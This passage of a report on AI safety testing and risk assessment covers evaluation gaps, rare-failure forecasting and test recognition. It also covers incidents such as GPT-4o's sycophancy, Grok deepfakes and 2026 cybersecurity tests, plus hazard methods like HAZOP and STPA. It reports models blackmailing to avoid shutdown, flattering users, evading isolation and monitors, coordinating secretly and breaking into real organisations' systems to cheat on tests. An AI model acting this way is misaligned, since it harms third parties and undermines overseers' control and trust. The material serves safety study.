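Some obvious remedies, such as a group chat or having the agents review each other's work, did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The best remedy was to make one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work.

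In a second experiment, on recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, teams again did worse. This time Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Diffusion of responsibility also explained less of the difference. All the models came from Anthropic, and goals that conflict this sharply may exaggerate the effect compared with ordinary work. Still, a developer could not have predicted how a team would behave from tests of one agent, or even from tests of a team on a different job.

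### Different tools and different users

Almost all of the training Anthropic used to teach Claude 4 to avoid harmful behaviour consisted of chat conversations in which the model had no tools. That had been enough for earlier models, which people mostly used for chat. But when researchers put Claude 4 in fictional workplaces and gave it tools, it sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that gaps in the safety training were largely to blame. Adding descriptions of tools to the training conversations helped, even though the tools were of no use for the requests in them.

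Tests have the same weakness when their prompts differ from what users type. OpenAI keeps a collection of difficult prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. Williams and colleagues checked whether results on this collection predicted which kinds of misbehaviour would become more or less common in real use. Where the rate changed by at least half, the difficult prompts predicted the direction correctly in seven of 13 cases, about as often as chance. Replies to real conversations predicted it correctly in 12. The difficult prompts are still useful because they show how a model behaves under stress, which ordinary conversations rarely do.

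Tests with realistic prompts can still give misleading results if the tools behave differently from those in the live product. For the later GPT-5.4, the replayed conversations predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies. The rate after release was 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times the predicted rate. Most of the largest prediction errors came from differences between the replay environment and the live product. Without those differences, the largest error for any behaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5.

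Old conversations also contain no examples of a model using a tool that nobody had connected yet. Williams and colleagues warn against relying on their forecasts when a model gains a major new way to act.

### Rare failures at scale

Suppose a system has run 3,000 times without a failure. How high could its failure rate still be? If each run fails with probability *p*, and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* runs with no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians look for the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

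(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If a system completes 3,000 test runs without a failure, the rule of three puts the upper limit on its failure rate, at 95% confidence, at 3 ÷ 3,000, or 0.1%. If people use the system ten million times a day, that result is consistent with up to 10,000 failures a day. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, testers would need 30 million runs without a failure.

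The true rate may be much lower than the limit, or even zero. It may also be higher if the runs don't meet the rule's assumptions. Asking 30 questions 100 times each produces 3,000 results but reveals little about a 31st question. The runs must also resemble real use, and an attacker looking for a weakness does not choose questions at random.

#### Forecasting failures that testers have not seen

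Testers can measure how likely a question is to produce a bad behaviour, which tells them more than whether the model failed once. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this the question's elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A question that produces the behaviour once in 10,000 tries looks harmless after one try, but testers can measure its elicitation probability by sampling many answers or by computing the probability that the model assigns to a specific harmful text.

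The method has three steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability of each question in a test set of, say, 1,000.
2. Take the ten questions with the highest probabilities and see how steeply the worst cases rise as the number of questions grows.
3. Extend that trend to the number of questions expected after release.

The trend comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies rare extremes, such as the worst flood in a century. If *Q*(*n*) is the elicitation probability exceeded by only one question in *n*, the method assumes that −log *Q*(*n*) shrinks by the same proportion every time *n* grows tenfold.

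For example, suppose testers ask only 1,000 questions. The worst question in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of working, and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-100,000 chance, so −log₁₀ *Q* falls from 6 to 5, a drop of one sixth. If it falls by the same proportion with each further tenfold increase in questions, it reaches 4.17 and then 3.47. The worst question in 10,000 should then work about once in 15,000 tries, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 3,000.

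Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. Using 900 questions to predict the worst result among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of forecasts. Over a wider range of settings, the figure was 72%. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the questions. A forecast that is too low makes a system look safer than it is. The errors could still be large, averaging a factor of about 50 across these settings.

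Jones and colleagues also tested whether different instructions from a customer would lead a model to seek power or resist being shut down. The model chose between two answers, and the forecast of the highest probability of a bad choice was off by an average of five percentage points. They acknowledge that multiple-choice answers may not match what a model does in open-ended work.

The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of questions, while a popular model answers billions. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to continue beyond that range but have not shown that it does. They also drew the test questions and the later questions from the same source, so the method does not help with new kinds of users. Nor can it forecast a behaviour that nobody has named, because there is no elicitation probability to measure.

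#### Why rare behaviour is still hard to study

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of two rare failures, in which a model writes far too much or repeats itself. The program finds the prompts that produce the longest tenth of replies, searches near those for prompts that produce even longer ones, and continues in stages. If each stage keeps one prompt in ten, five stages reach behaviour with a probability of one in 100,000. As few as 200 runs were enough to estimate the probability of severe cases. However, the prompts came from an artificial distribution, so the results are useful for comparing models but do not predict how often real users will see the problem.

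This works because length is a matter of degree, and a fairly long reply is a step towards a very long one. An agent either tries to hack a website or it doesn't, so there may be no partial success to build on. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested methods that get only yes-or-no answers. They collected a billion replies from a small model and picked out rare behaviours, such as swearing or switching into Chinese, some of which occurred only once in 100,000 replies. They then asked whether any method could produce realistic examples of them without so much sampling.

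None of the methods was both efficient and accurate. Telling a model to swear is easy, but the swearing it produces is unlike what the model does unprompted. Training a copy on real examples gave more realistic results, but someone first had to find those examples, which took the most resources. These were short replies from a tiny model, with behaviours that a simple text search could detect, so harmful actions by a large agent are likely to be harder still.

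### Tests that a model can recognise

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its score will make it look safer than it is. Williams and colleagues measured how easily GPT-5.2 could distinguish tests from real conversations. They showed transcripts to separate copies of the model and asked whether each transcript came from an evaluation. The copies answered yes at least 98.9% of the time for every group of standard tests, compared with 5.4% of the time for real conversations. Most tests were recognisable from their format, for example because the questions looked like an exam.

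A model that can recognise a test when asked may not notice one unprompted and act on it, so Williams and colleagues also looked at the reasoning the model wrote while it worked. In one set of alignment tests, the model mentioned being evaluated in about 27% of transcripts, compared with about 0.02% of real conversations. Such reasoning was also more likely to affect the model's decisions in these tests than in the replayed conversations. It is less clear how much this changes overall scores, and the effect probably varies from test to test.

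Replaying real conversations removes most of the clues that a conversation is a test. The copies labelled 5.1% of replayed conversations as evaluations, almost the same share as for real ones. But some situations, such as an attempt to steal a model, are too rare or too dangerous to take from real use, so testers have to invent them.

### Training to the test

A developer that finds a problem in a test will usually try to train it away. Kutasov and colleagues studied Anthropic's attempt to do this with blackmail. They used three sets of fictional scenarios in which a model could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of the scenarios.

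The developer first generated scenarios similar to those in the test and trained the model on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour. This reduced the rate of misbehaviour on the test only to 15%. When the examples also included careful reasoning about why the good choice was right, the rate fell to 3%, and with more of these examples it fell to about 1%. But training on scenarios so close to the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits, which covered a wider range of situations, so the developer had made the problem much harder to detect without solving it.

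In another set of training examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice, so the model did not face the dilemma itself. Training on these examples matched the improvement on the blackmail tests with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better on the broader audit. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that explaining the reasons for good behaviour carries over to new situations better than giving examples alone. They worked mainly with Anthropic's small and medium-sized models and say they do not fully understand why some of the methods work.

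The production models showed the same pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like the test, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in unfamiliar situations, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have this training. Developers can guard against this by keeping some tests out of training, as long as those tests differ enough from the training scenarios.

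### Unstated assumptions

Anyone who argues that a system is safe because it passed a test is relying on assumptions, which are rarely listed alongside published scores. Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want developers to state and defend these assumptions. They identify three that apply to existing models, and find each easier to defend when the risk is people misusing the model than when it is the model acting on its own.

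| Assumption | If people misuse the system | If the system acts on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators have considered every relevant route to harm | Perhaps defensible, with expert help | Much harder to defend |
| A model that fails the proxy task would fail the real one | Perhaps defensible, with expert help | No clear way to defend it |
| Evaluators have drawn out the model's full ability | Perhaps defensible, if testers have more access than attackers | No clear way to defend it |

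The second assumption, that a model needs the tested ability to cause the harm, is easy to overlook. Suppose a developer tests whether a model can write a convincing phishing email, assuming that an attacker must trick an employee to get into a network. If the model can find a flaw in the network's software, it doesn't need the email, so failing the test doesn't show that the model can't help an attacker get in.

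Forecasts about future models need more assumptions. Developers often plan to watch for a weaker ability that should appear before a dangerous one, and to stop when they see it. Barnett and Thiergart point out that the weaker ability may not be necessary for the dangerous one, or that both may appear at the same time. Even if the weaker ability appears first, the dangerous one may follow before the next scheduled test. They do not think anyone can currently justify relying on a long enough gap between the two.

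Under the proposal, developers would publish their assumptions and the reasons for them, leaving out anything that would help an attacker, and outside experts would review what they published. Regulators could then halt development if the reasons were inadequate, even if no test had found anything dangerous.

The first part is easy to support because it costs little compared with building a frontier model and lets other people spot gaps. If a developer wrote "we assume that no customer will let this model reschedule repairs", an electricity company could reply that it was about to do so. The second part is much more demanding. Barnett and Thiergart say that developers cannot yet justify several of these assumptions, so applying the rule strictly would probably stop frontier development now. People who think the danger is extreme may welcome that, but others will object that a standard no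 company can meet does not help a regulator distinguish careful companies from careless ones.

A later and more flexible proposal, *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026), recommends a "Validity Case", which examines whether the measurements support the claim and apply to the people and setting in question. Completing a checklist is not enough, and how much evidence an assessor should demand depends on how severe an error would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and what the alternatives are. The developer would supply evidence about what the model can do, and the organisation using it would show that this evidence applies locally. The electricity company, for example, would have to explain why test results from a chat window apply to an agent that controls its repair schedule.

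### Which failures would better tests prevent?

A failure calls for better tests if the testers would have caught it with unlimited time and money but the same list of dangers. Otherwise, it calls for a wider search for dangers.

| Why the test missed the harm | Would better tests from the same list catch it? |
|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | Mostly, with larger budgets, better tools and more attempts |
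| The model recognised the test | Often, with more realistic tests |
| Training improved only the score | Yes, if some tests stay out of training |
| The failure was rare | Sometimes, with more runs or a forecast |
| Tools or users were different | Only if testers know about the real setting |
| Several things combined | Only if someone has thought of the combination |
| Nobody listed the pathway | No, except by luck |

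Unstated assumptions can hide any of these problems. Stating the assumptions gives other people a chance to notice a weak test or an overlooked danger, though it does not fix the test or find the danger.

The first four rows support the case for selective testing. A developer worried about biological weapons already knows what to look for, but may still underestimate its model because the tests are too short or too easy for the model to recognise as tests. A wider search for hazards would not correct that error. Spending more on the biology tests could prevent more harm than adding 200 hazards to a list and examining each one briefly.

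The last three rows support searching more widely for dangers. Testing for a danger may take little work once someone has thought of it. Srinivasan and colleagues needed only about 30 runs of each arrangement to measure how a team of agents differed from a single agent, but someone first had to suspect a difference.

The hardest failures to catch are those that are both rare and missing from the list of risks being tested. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophe that happens once in ten million conversations. Replaying a million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including it, and the auditors would still have to recognise it as a problem.

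## Which incidents did testing miss, and which dangers did it catch?

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update because the model had become too flattering. The following winter, people used Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to undress real people in photographs. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each confirmed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests.

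Critics of selective testing can cite all three incidents, but a wider search for hazards helps most when a company does not already know about the danger. It would have changed little if the company knew about the danger and gave it low priority.

Hindsight bias makes this hard to judge fairly, because people who know how something turned out overestimate how easily anyone could have predicted it. A reader of an accident report sees one chain of events, each seeming to lead to the next, but the people in charge beforehand had hundreds of possible chains to worry about and did not know which one mattered. Even if a search had listed the right pathway, it might have been one entry among hundreds, with nobody assigned to it.

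Documents written before an incident partly avoid hindsight bias, because the outcome could not have influenced them, but they can still mislead. At a large company, somebody has probably worried about almost any accident before it happens, and people will find that person's email afterward. The email is much weaker evidence if the same person also sent fifty warnings about problems that never happened.

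### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April 2025. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

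OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's checks before the launch:

- Automated tests of skills such as maths and coding, and of the model's behaviour, generally looked good.
- Safety tests dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and also covered high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide.
- The small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it.
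- Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before launch said that it "felt" slightly off. Some were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery.

None of these checks specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between good numbers and a vague unease, and it went with the numbers.

The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the training signal that had limited flattery.

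OpenAI staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's published rules for its models discouraged it. Its researchers were also studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but the launch process did not yet include their work. A systematic search would have identified sycophancy as a risk, but OpenAI had more or less done so already in its rules.

A search for risks might still have led OpenAI to take sycophancy more seriously. The company wrote that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier and had not been a primary focus. Flattery that is only a nuisance in a coding assistant can be dangerous for someone deciding whether to stop taking their medication. An assessor who examined who was using the system, and for what, would have had reason to treat sycophancy as a safety problem.

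Hindsight probably makes the expert testers look wiser than they were. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly its first year. If the testers found most of those updates slightly off, OpenAI's decision to overrule them on this one was less foolish than it looks.

Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also said that problems with honesty, reliability or personality could now block a launch, even if user trials looked good and the only evidence of a problem was people's judgement. This rule addresses the failure because testers' doubts had carried little formal weight. The company also planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and to announce even small changes along with their known limitations.

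### Sexual images of real people

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, a version of which is built into X. Around the end of 2025, people used it to make pictures of others undressed or in revealing clothes, and there were reports of sexualised images of children. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. According to Computer Weekly, it found that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those images showed people who appeared to be women. Not every such picture was of a real person who objected, so these figures are only a rough guide to the scale of the abuse.

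The UK's online safety regulator, Ofcom (2026), contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) quotes a statement from around that time which blamed unexpected results on "adversarial hacking of Grok prompts" and promised to "fix the bug immediately". Late on 14 January, xAI limited image editing for all Grok users, according to Reuters' *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue* (2026). The next morning, people in the UK, France and Belgium could reportedly still make images of real people in swimwear, Taylor Wessing noted.

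"Bug" is a poor description of Grok's sexual deepfakes, because such images were a familiar problem years before Grok could edit photographs. Anyone listing ways to abuse an image editor would probably have thought of them within minutes. It is unclear what xAI tested beforehand, or whether anyone there considered the danger and decided to accept it. Ofcom set out to establish, among other things, whether X had updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to its service (SCL, *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery*, 2026).

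X's role is easier to overlook. *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*, by the law firm CMS, points out that building Grok into X gave it a much wider audience. The victim's photograph, the tool that alters it and the people who know the victim may all be on the same site. A test of the image model could measure how often it undresses someone on request, but not how far the picture spreads. To find this route to harm, an assessor has to look at the model and the platform together. UK law has a similar gap. Ofcom could investigate X as a platform, but it acknowledged that the Online Safety Act has limitations on AI chatbots.

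EU lawmakers and member states agreed in May 2026 to ban AI systems that make sexualised deepfakes. The agreement followed what Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) called global outrage over Grok. The ban took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It covers child sexual abuse material and realistic intimate or sexually explicit images of an identifiable person who has not explicitly consented. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

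The ban also covers products made for other purposes. Companies may not put a system on the EU market without reasonable safety measures against such images, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples. A company will struggle to defend its safeguards as reasonable if it has never tested them, so the law in effect adds such images to the dangers that every maker of image generators has to test for.

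Lawmakers added rules on using AI to undress people in photographs only after the harm had spread. Neither California's definition of catastrophic risk nor the four specified risks in the EU's Code of Practice cover this danger. xAI, which signed the Code, could have found it through the Code's open search for other risks, but might then have dropped it because it does not take frontier capabilities.

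### Cybersecurity tests that reached real organisations

To find out whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, testers often run a capture-the-flag exercise, in which they tell the model to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. They usually switch off some of the public version's safeguards to see what the underlying model can do. In 2026, models in such tests attacked real systems. Several of the incidents happened in tests by Irregular, a security company that works for many leading developers.

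| Developer and tester | When it happened | When it became public | What the models reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, own tests | July 2026 | 21 July | Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and OpenAI's own research systems |
| Anthropic, with Irregular | April to July | 30 July | Three organisations |
| OpenAI, with Irregular | By late July | 4 August | One website |
| OpenAI and another developer, with the UK's AISI | Late July | 4 August | Internet services outside the simulated network |
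| Meta, with Irregular | By early August | 5 August | One organisation |
| Google, with Irregular | May | 18 September | Three companies |

The most serious incident happened in OpenAI's own tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models got around the controls that should have kept them offline. They left messages for one another, although most of them should have been working alone. They then ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They were trying to cheat on the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed among themselves. Most of the agents already had the text they needed, but wrongly concluded that the scoring would also check how they had found it.

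OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of these runs led to break-ins at three organisations. In the worst case, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's real data. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins. About one run in 23,500 led to a break-in, but the rate may have been much higher among runs that had internet access by mistake.

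Anthropic had told its models that they were offline and in a simulation, so they mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise. The oldest of the three models carried on after recognising that its target was real. Another suspected that its target was real but then reasoned that it was still in a simulation, and the newest stopped. Google's model also stopped when it recognised that it was inside real companies' systems, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). Anthropic warns against concluding much from its three incidents, which were not a controlled comparison.

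The software developer Simon Willison pointed out that Google had known about its incidents since July but disclosed them only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked. Google said it had not considered them serious enough to make public. Other incidents may not have been disclosed, so the number of known cases is a poor measure of how often such incidents happen.

#### Did anyone know that a test could do this?

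The developers were testing whether their models could help someone else attack a network, and they paid less attention to whether the test itself could lead to a real attack. Anthropic admits that a test range may look low-risk because everything inside it is fictional.

OpenAI knew about the general danger, and had isolated its test systems and checked the isolation. It also had automated monitors that read the reasoning a model writes as it works. It ran them on many of its large training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and saw models getting online without permission. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand what it meant, and the tests resumed.

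A documented search for risks might have helped here, even though people inside the company already knew some of what had happened. The team could have recorded what it had seen in a risk register, and the leaders could have checked it before restarting the tests. It is less clear that anyone would have predicted that agents with different tasks would pool their work. OpenAI found earlier, rarer examples of this only when it investigated.

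OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. It also says it used the investigation's findings to improve how well its monitors detect this kind of behaviour. The first claim may well be right, but a detector tends to do well on an incident its makers have already studied. The company is more cautious about the warnings in May, writing that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals should have led to a faster response.

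The Irregular tests are a clearer case for systematic search. Anthropic and Irregular each believed that the test machines were offline, and neither checked properly. Assessors who considered what would happen if each safeguard in turn was missing would almost certainly have asked about the internet connection. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

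One tester's mistake affected four developers. An Irregular spokesperson said that Meta's incident involved the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" as Anthropic's, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Sabin reported that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, leaving room for different assumptions about how the tests would run. A developer could have missed this problem even after searching its own systems thoroughly, because it was the kind of blind spot between firms that Ziosi and colleagues described.

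The incidents in AISI's tests had a different cause. AISI deliberately connected the models to the internet so that they could download tools as a real attacker would. In a separate notice, OpenAI (2026) said that AISI had found 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of the test, two of them involving an OpenAI model. AISI had specified which networks the models could attack but not how they could use the internet. AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and staff contained the activity within about an hour.

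Better elicitation can therefore make a test more dangerous, and it needs stronger containment. Most of the agents behind OpenAI's incident, for example, used an extremely large amount of reasoning.

#### Consequences

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI now requires monitoring of its stronger models' reasoning in all tests and reinforcement learning where they use tools. When staff receive one of the most severe alerts, they should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

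Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it began its review, and promised to monitor tests more closely and check its suppliers more thoroughly. A summary labelled "AI generated" in the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) adds that the company temporarily halted training. A letter to Meta from the Office of US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called the incidents the first publicly confirmed cases of frontier models launching unauthorised attacks on their own.

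The European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. In October, the Commission had asked both companies for more detail about the breaches, including whether they had affected organisations in the EU. A spokesperson said the Commission was still assessing the replies. Fines could reach 3% of yearly sales.

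The AI Act exempts research, and legal experts have questioned whether it covers incidents that occur during testing. The people who spoke to Bloomberg said the breaches could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the exemption applies, developers could face fewer legal duties when testing a model without its safeguards than when selling it with them.

### Dangers that tests found in time

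Anthropic began testing its models' hacking skills in February 2025, with 40 capture-the-flag challenges for Claude Sonnet 3.7. It added harder tests as the models improved, and it uses the results to design safeguards. In spring 2026, the company concluded that it could release a new model, Mythos, only to a small group of trusted organisations (Fortune, 2026). Companies including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase joined a project to secure the world's critical software against the "severe" fallout the model could cause. OpenAI later introduced a cybersecurity version of ChatGPT that only defenders of critical systems could use.

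Mythos is a good argument for selective testing, because every developer had listed cyberattacks as a risk for years. Anthropic only needed tests hard enough to show how good the model was at cyberattacks.

Successes are harder to judge than failures, though. Nobody knows how much damage a general release of Mythos would have done, and a company may benefit from a reputation for building models too powerful to sell. If nothing goes wrong, people may also decide in hindsight that the danger was never serious and that the precautions were a waste.

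The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that can act on websites for its user. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have used them to take over the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. A demonstration attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. These details come from OpenAI's account, as summarised in BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025).

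The CAISI team combined ordinary software flaws with weaknesses in the AI system, so testing each separately could have missed the danger. The case is evidence that red teams can find such combinations, but CAISI found the flaws only after release, even though it had early access to the system.

OpenAI also paused a pre-release model in 2026 after the model escaped a test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. OpenAI described the incident on 20 July, the day before it disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The test environment failed to contain the model, but OpenAI learned about the behaviour before the public could use it.

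The Hugging Face breach also led to a new test of how readily a model attacks the computer systems around it during a cybersecurity exercise. OpenAI found that this tendency could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. That is reassuring for ChatGPT users, but developers will still need to test models without those protections.

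## What do hazard methods from other industries find, and what do they miss?

Before the cybersecurity tests of 2026 went wrong, neither Anthropic nor Irregular had properly checked that the test machines were offline. Engineers in the chemical, aerospace and nuclear industries have procedures that make people ask what would happen if each part of a system did not work as expected, including the parts that everyone believes are fine. Proposals for AI most often borrow these three:

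- A *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP) goes through a process and asks how each step could depart from the plan.
- *Failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA) goes through a system's components and asks how each could fail.
- *System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) goes through the commands that people and machines give, and asks when each would be dangerous.

There is good reason to think these methods make a search more thorough, but the evidence is much weaker for some supporters' claim that the results are complete.

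### HAZOP

Engineers at the British company ICI developed HAZOP for chemical plants in the 1960s. A team of people who know the plant sits down with a drawing of it and does the following:

1. They choose one part of the process, such as the pipe that carries cooling water to a reactor.
2. They state what should happen there, for instance that 100 litres of water flow through the pipe every minute.
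3. They combine this with a guideword. "No" gives no flow, "more" gives too much, "reverse" gives water running backwards, and "late" gives water that arrives after the reactor has already heated up.
4. For each departure that could really happen, they write down the causes, the consequences and any existing protection.
5. They go through the remaining guidewords, then move on to the next part.

Any engineer would think of a blocked pipe without help. The guidewords are more useful for something like reverse flow, which people may never have seen and might not bring up on their own.

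The electricity company could do the same with its AI agent. One step in the agent's work is to book each repair at the right site before the equipment fails.

| Guideword | Departure from the plan | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| No | The agent books no repair | A contractor's message lands in the spam folder |
| More | Two crews turn up for one job | Two people report the same fault |
| Late | The crew arrives after the failure | A manager has told the agent to cut overtime |
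| Other than | The crew goes to the wrong place | Two sites have almost the same name |

This might take a team ten minutes, and it includes the mix-up over the two north sites and the repairs the agent put off to save money. It misses the dispatchers forgetting how to plan by hand, because the agent does exactly what the company wants for eight months and never departs from the plan. An alert team member might raise the problem anyway, but none of the guidewords points to it.

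Ziosi and colleagues also describe the structured what-if technique, which is similar to HAZOP but looser. The team uses broad prompts such as "timing" and "amount" to come up with "what if" questions. The technique suits a system that does not yet have a detailed diagram.

### FMEA

FMEA starts from a list of parts. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) describes how analysts identify the ways each part can fail, work out the causes and effects, and score each failure by how severe it is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect. They multiply the three scores to get a *risk priority number*.

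Two failures of a transformer's temperature sensor can be compared by scoring each from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiplying the scores. If the sensor goes dead, the transformer could overheat, which is severe (9). This happens now and then (4), but the control room notices at once (1), so the product is 9 × 4 × 1 = 36. If the sensor reads too low, the overheating could be equally severe (9). This happens less often (2), but nobody is likely to notice (8), so the product is 9 × 2 × 8 = 144. The engineers should therefore deal with the false reading first, even though it is rarer.

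FMEA works well for machinery whose parts fail in familiar ways, but it has more trouble when the parts affect one another. In 2013, a battery malfunction on an airliner produced smoke and also cut power to the system for clearing it, so smoke reached the cabin. An analyst who examined the parts one at a time could have noted that the battery might smoke and that the aircraft had a system for clearing smoke, without noticing that a battery malfunction could disable that system.

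Sometimes a system fails even though every part of it works as its makers intended. A car rental company in Washington State fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. When customers drove the cars onto ferries and switched off their engines, the movement of the ferries set off the devices. The ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

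### STPA

Both examples come from the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018). Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed STPA for accidents like these. She treats safety as a matter of control. Pilots control an aircraft, air traffic controllers direct the pilots, and regulators set rules for all of them. Control can fail because a part breaks, but also because somebody gives a sensible order based on wrong information.

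The method has four steps:

1. *Decide what to prevent.* Analysts list the losses they want to avoid, such as deaths or a leak of private data. They then list the hazards, a word that STPA reserves for dangerous states of the whole system, such as two aircraft flying too close together. Leveson and Thomas suggest no more than about ten, because gaps are harder to spot in a long list.
2. *Draw who controls what.* Arrows pointing down show commands, and arrows pointing up show feedback. Each person or machine in charge also has a picture of the situation, which may be wrong, and some way of deciding what to do. The drawing itself can reveal problems, such as a person who has to make a decision but never receives the information it depends on.
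3. *Find the unsafe commands.* For each command, analysts ask when it would be dangerous not to give it, to give it, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to keep it up for too long or not long enough.
4. *Explain how each could happen.* Analysts write scenarios that lead to the unsafe command. They also look for ways in which somebody could give the right command and nothing would happen.

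### Rolling back a model

Suppose a company updates its chatbot, and a release team can decide whether to restore the previous version. In *STPA for Software Systems*, Klein, Holthaus and Barroso (2025), who work at Google, analyze the same decision for an ordinary online service there. The decision is harder for a chatbot because a new model can do harm while all the servers are running normally.

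The two losses the company wants to avoid are injury to users and the loss of a service that people depend on. The matching hazards are that the live model gives dangerous advice and that the chatbot is unavailable. The release team orders the rollback, and deployment software carries it out. The team gets feedback from automated test scores, users' ratings and complaints, and a log of when each version went live.

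| Type | Unsafe version of the command |
|---|---|
| Not given | The team does not roll back while the new model is telling users to stop taking their medication |
| Given wrongly | The team rolls back to a version with a security flaw that the update had fixed |
| Wrong time | The team rolls back two weeks after the first serious complaints |
| Wrong duration | The rollback stops when only some users have the old version again |

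Whether a rollback is safe depends on the circumstances, so each entry must state them. Analysts then turn the entries into rules, such as "The team must start a rollback within two hours of confirming that the model gives dangerous advice."

Leveson and Thomas ask about duration only for actions that take some time. A rollback qualifies if the company moves users over gradually, as OpenAI did over about a day with GPT-4o in April 2025. If the company could switch everyone at once, the analysts would mark the duration row as not applicable.

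#### Why the team might not roll back

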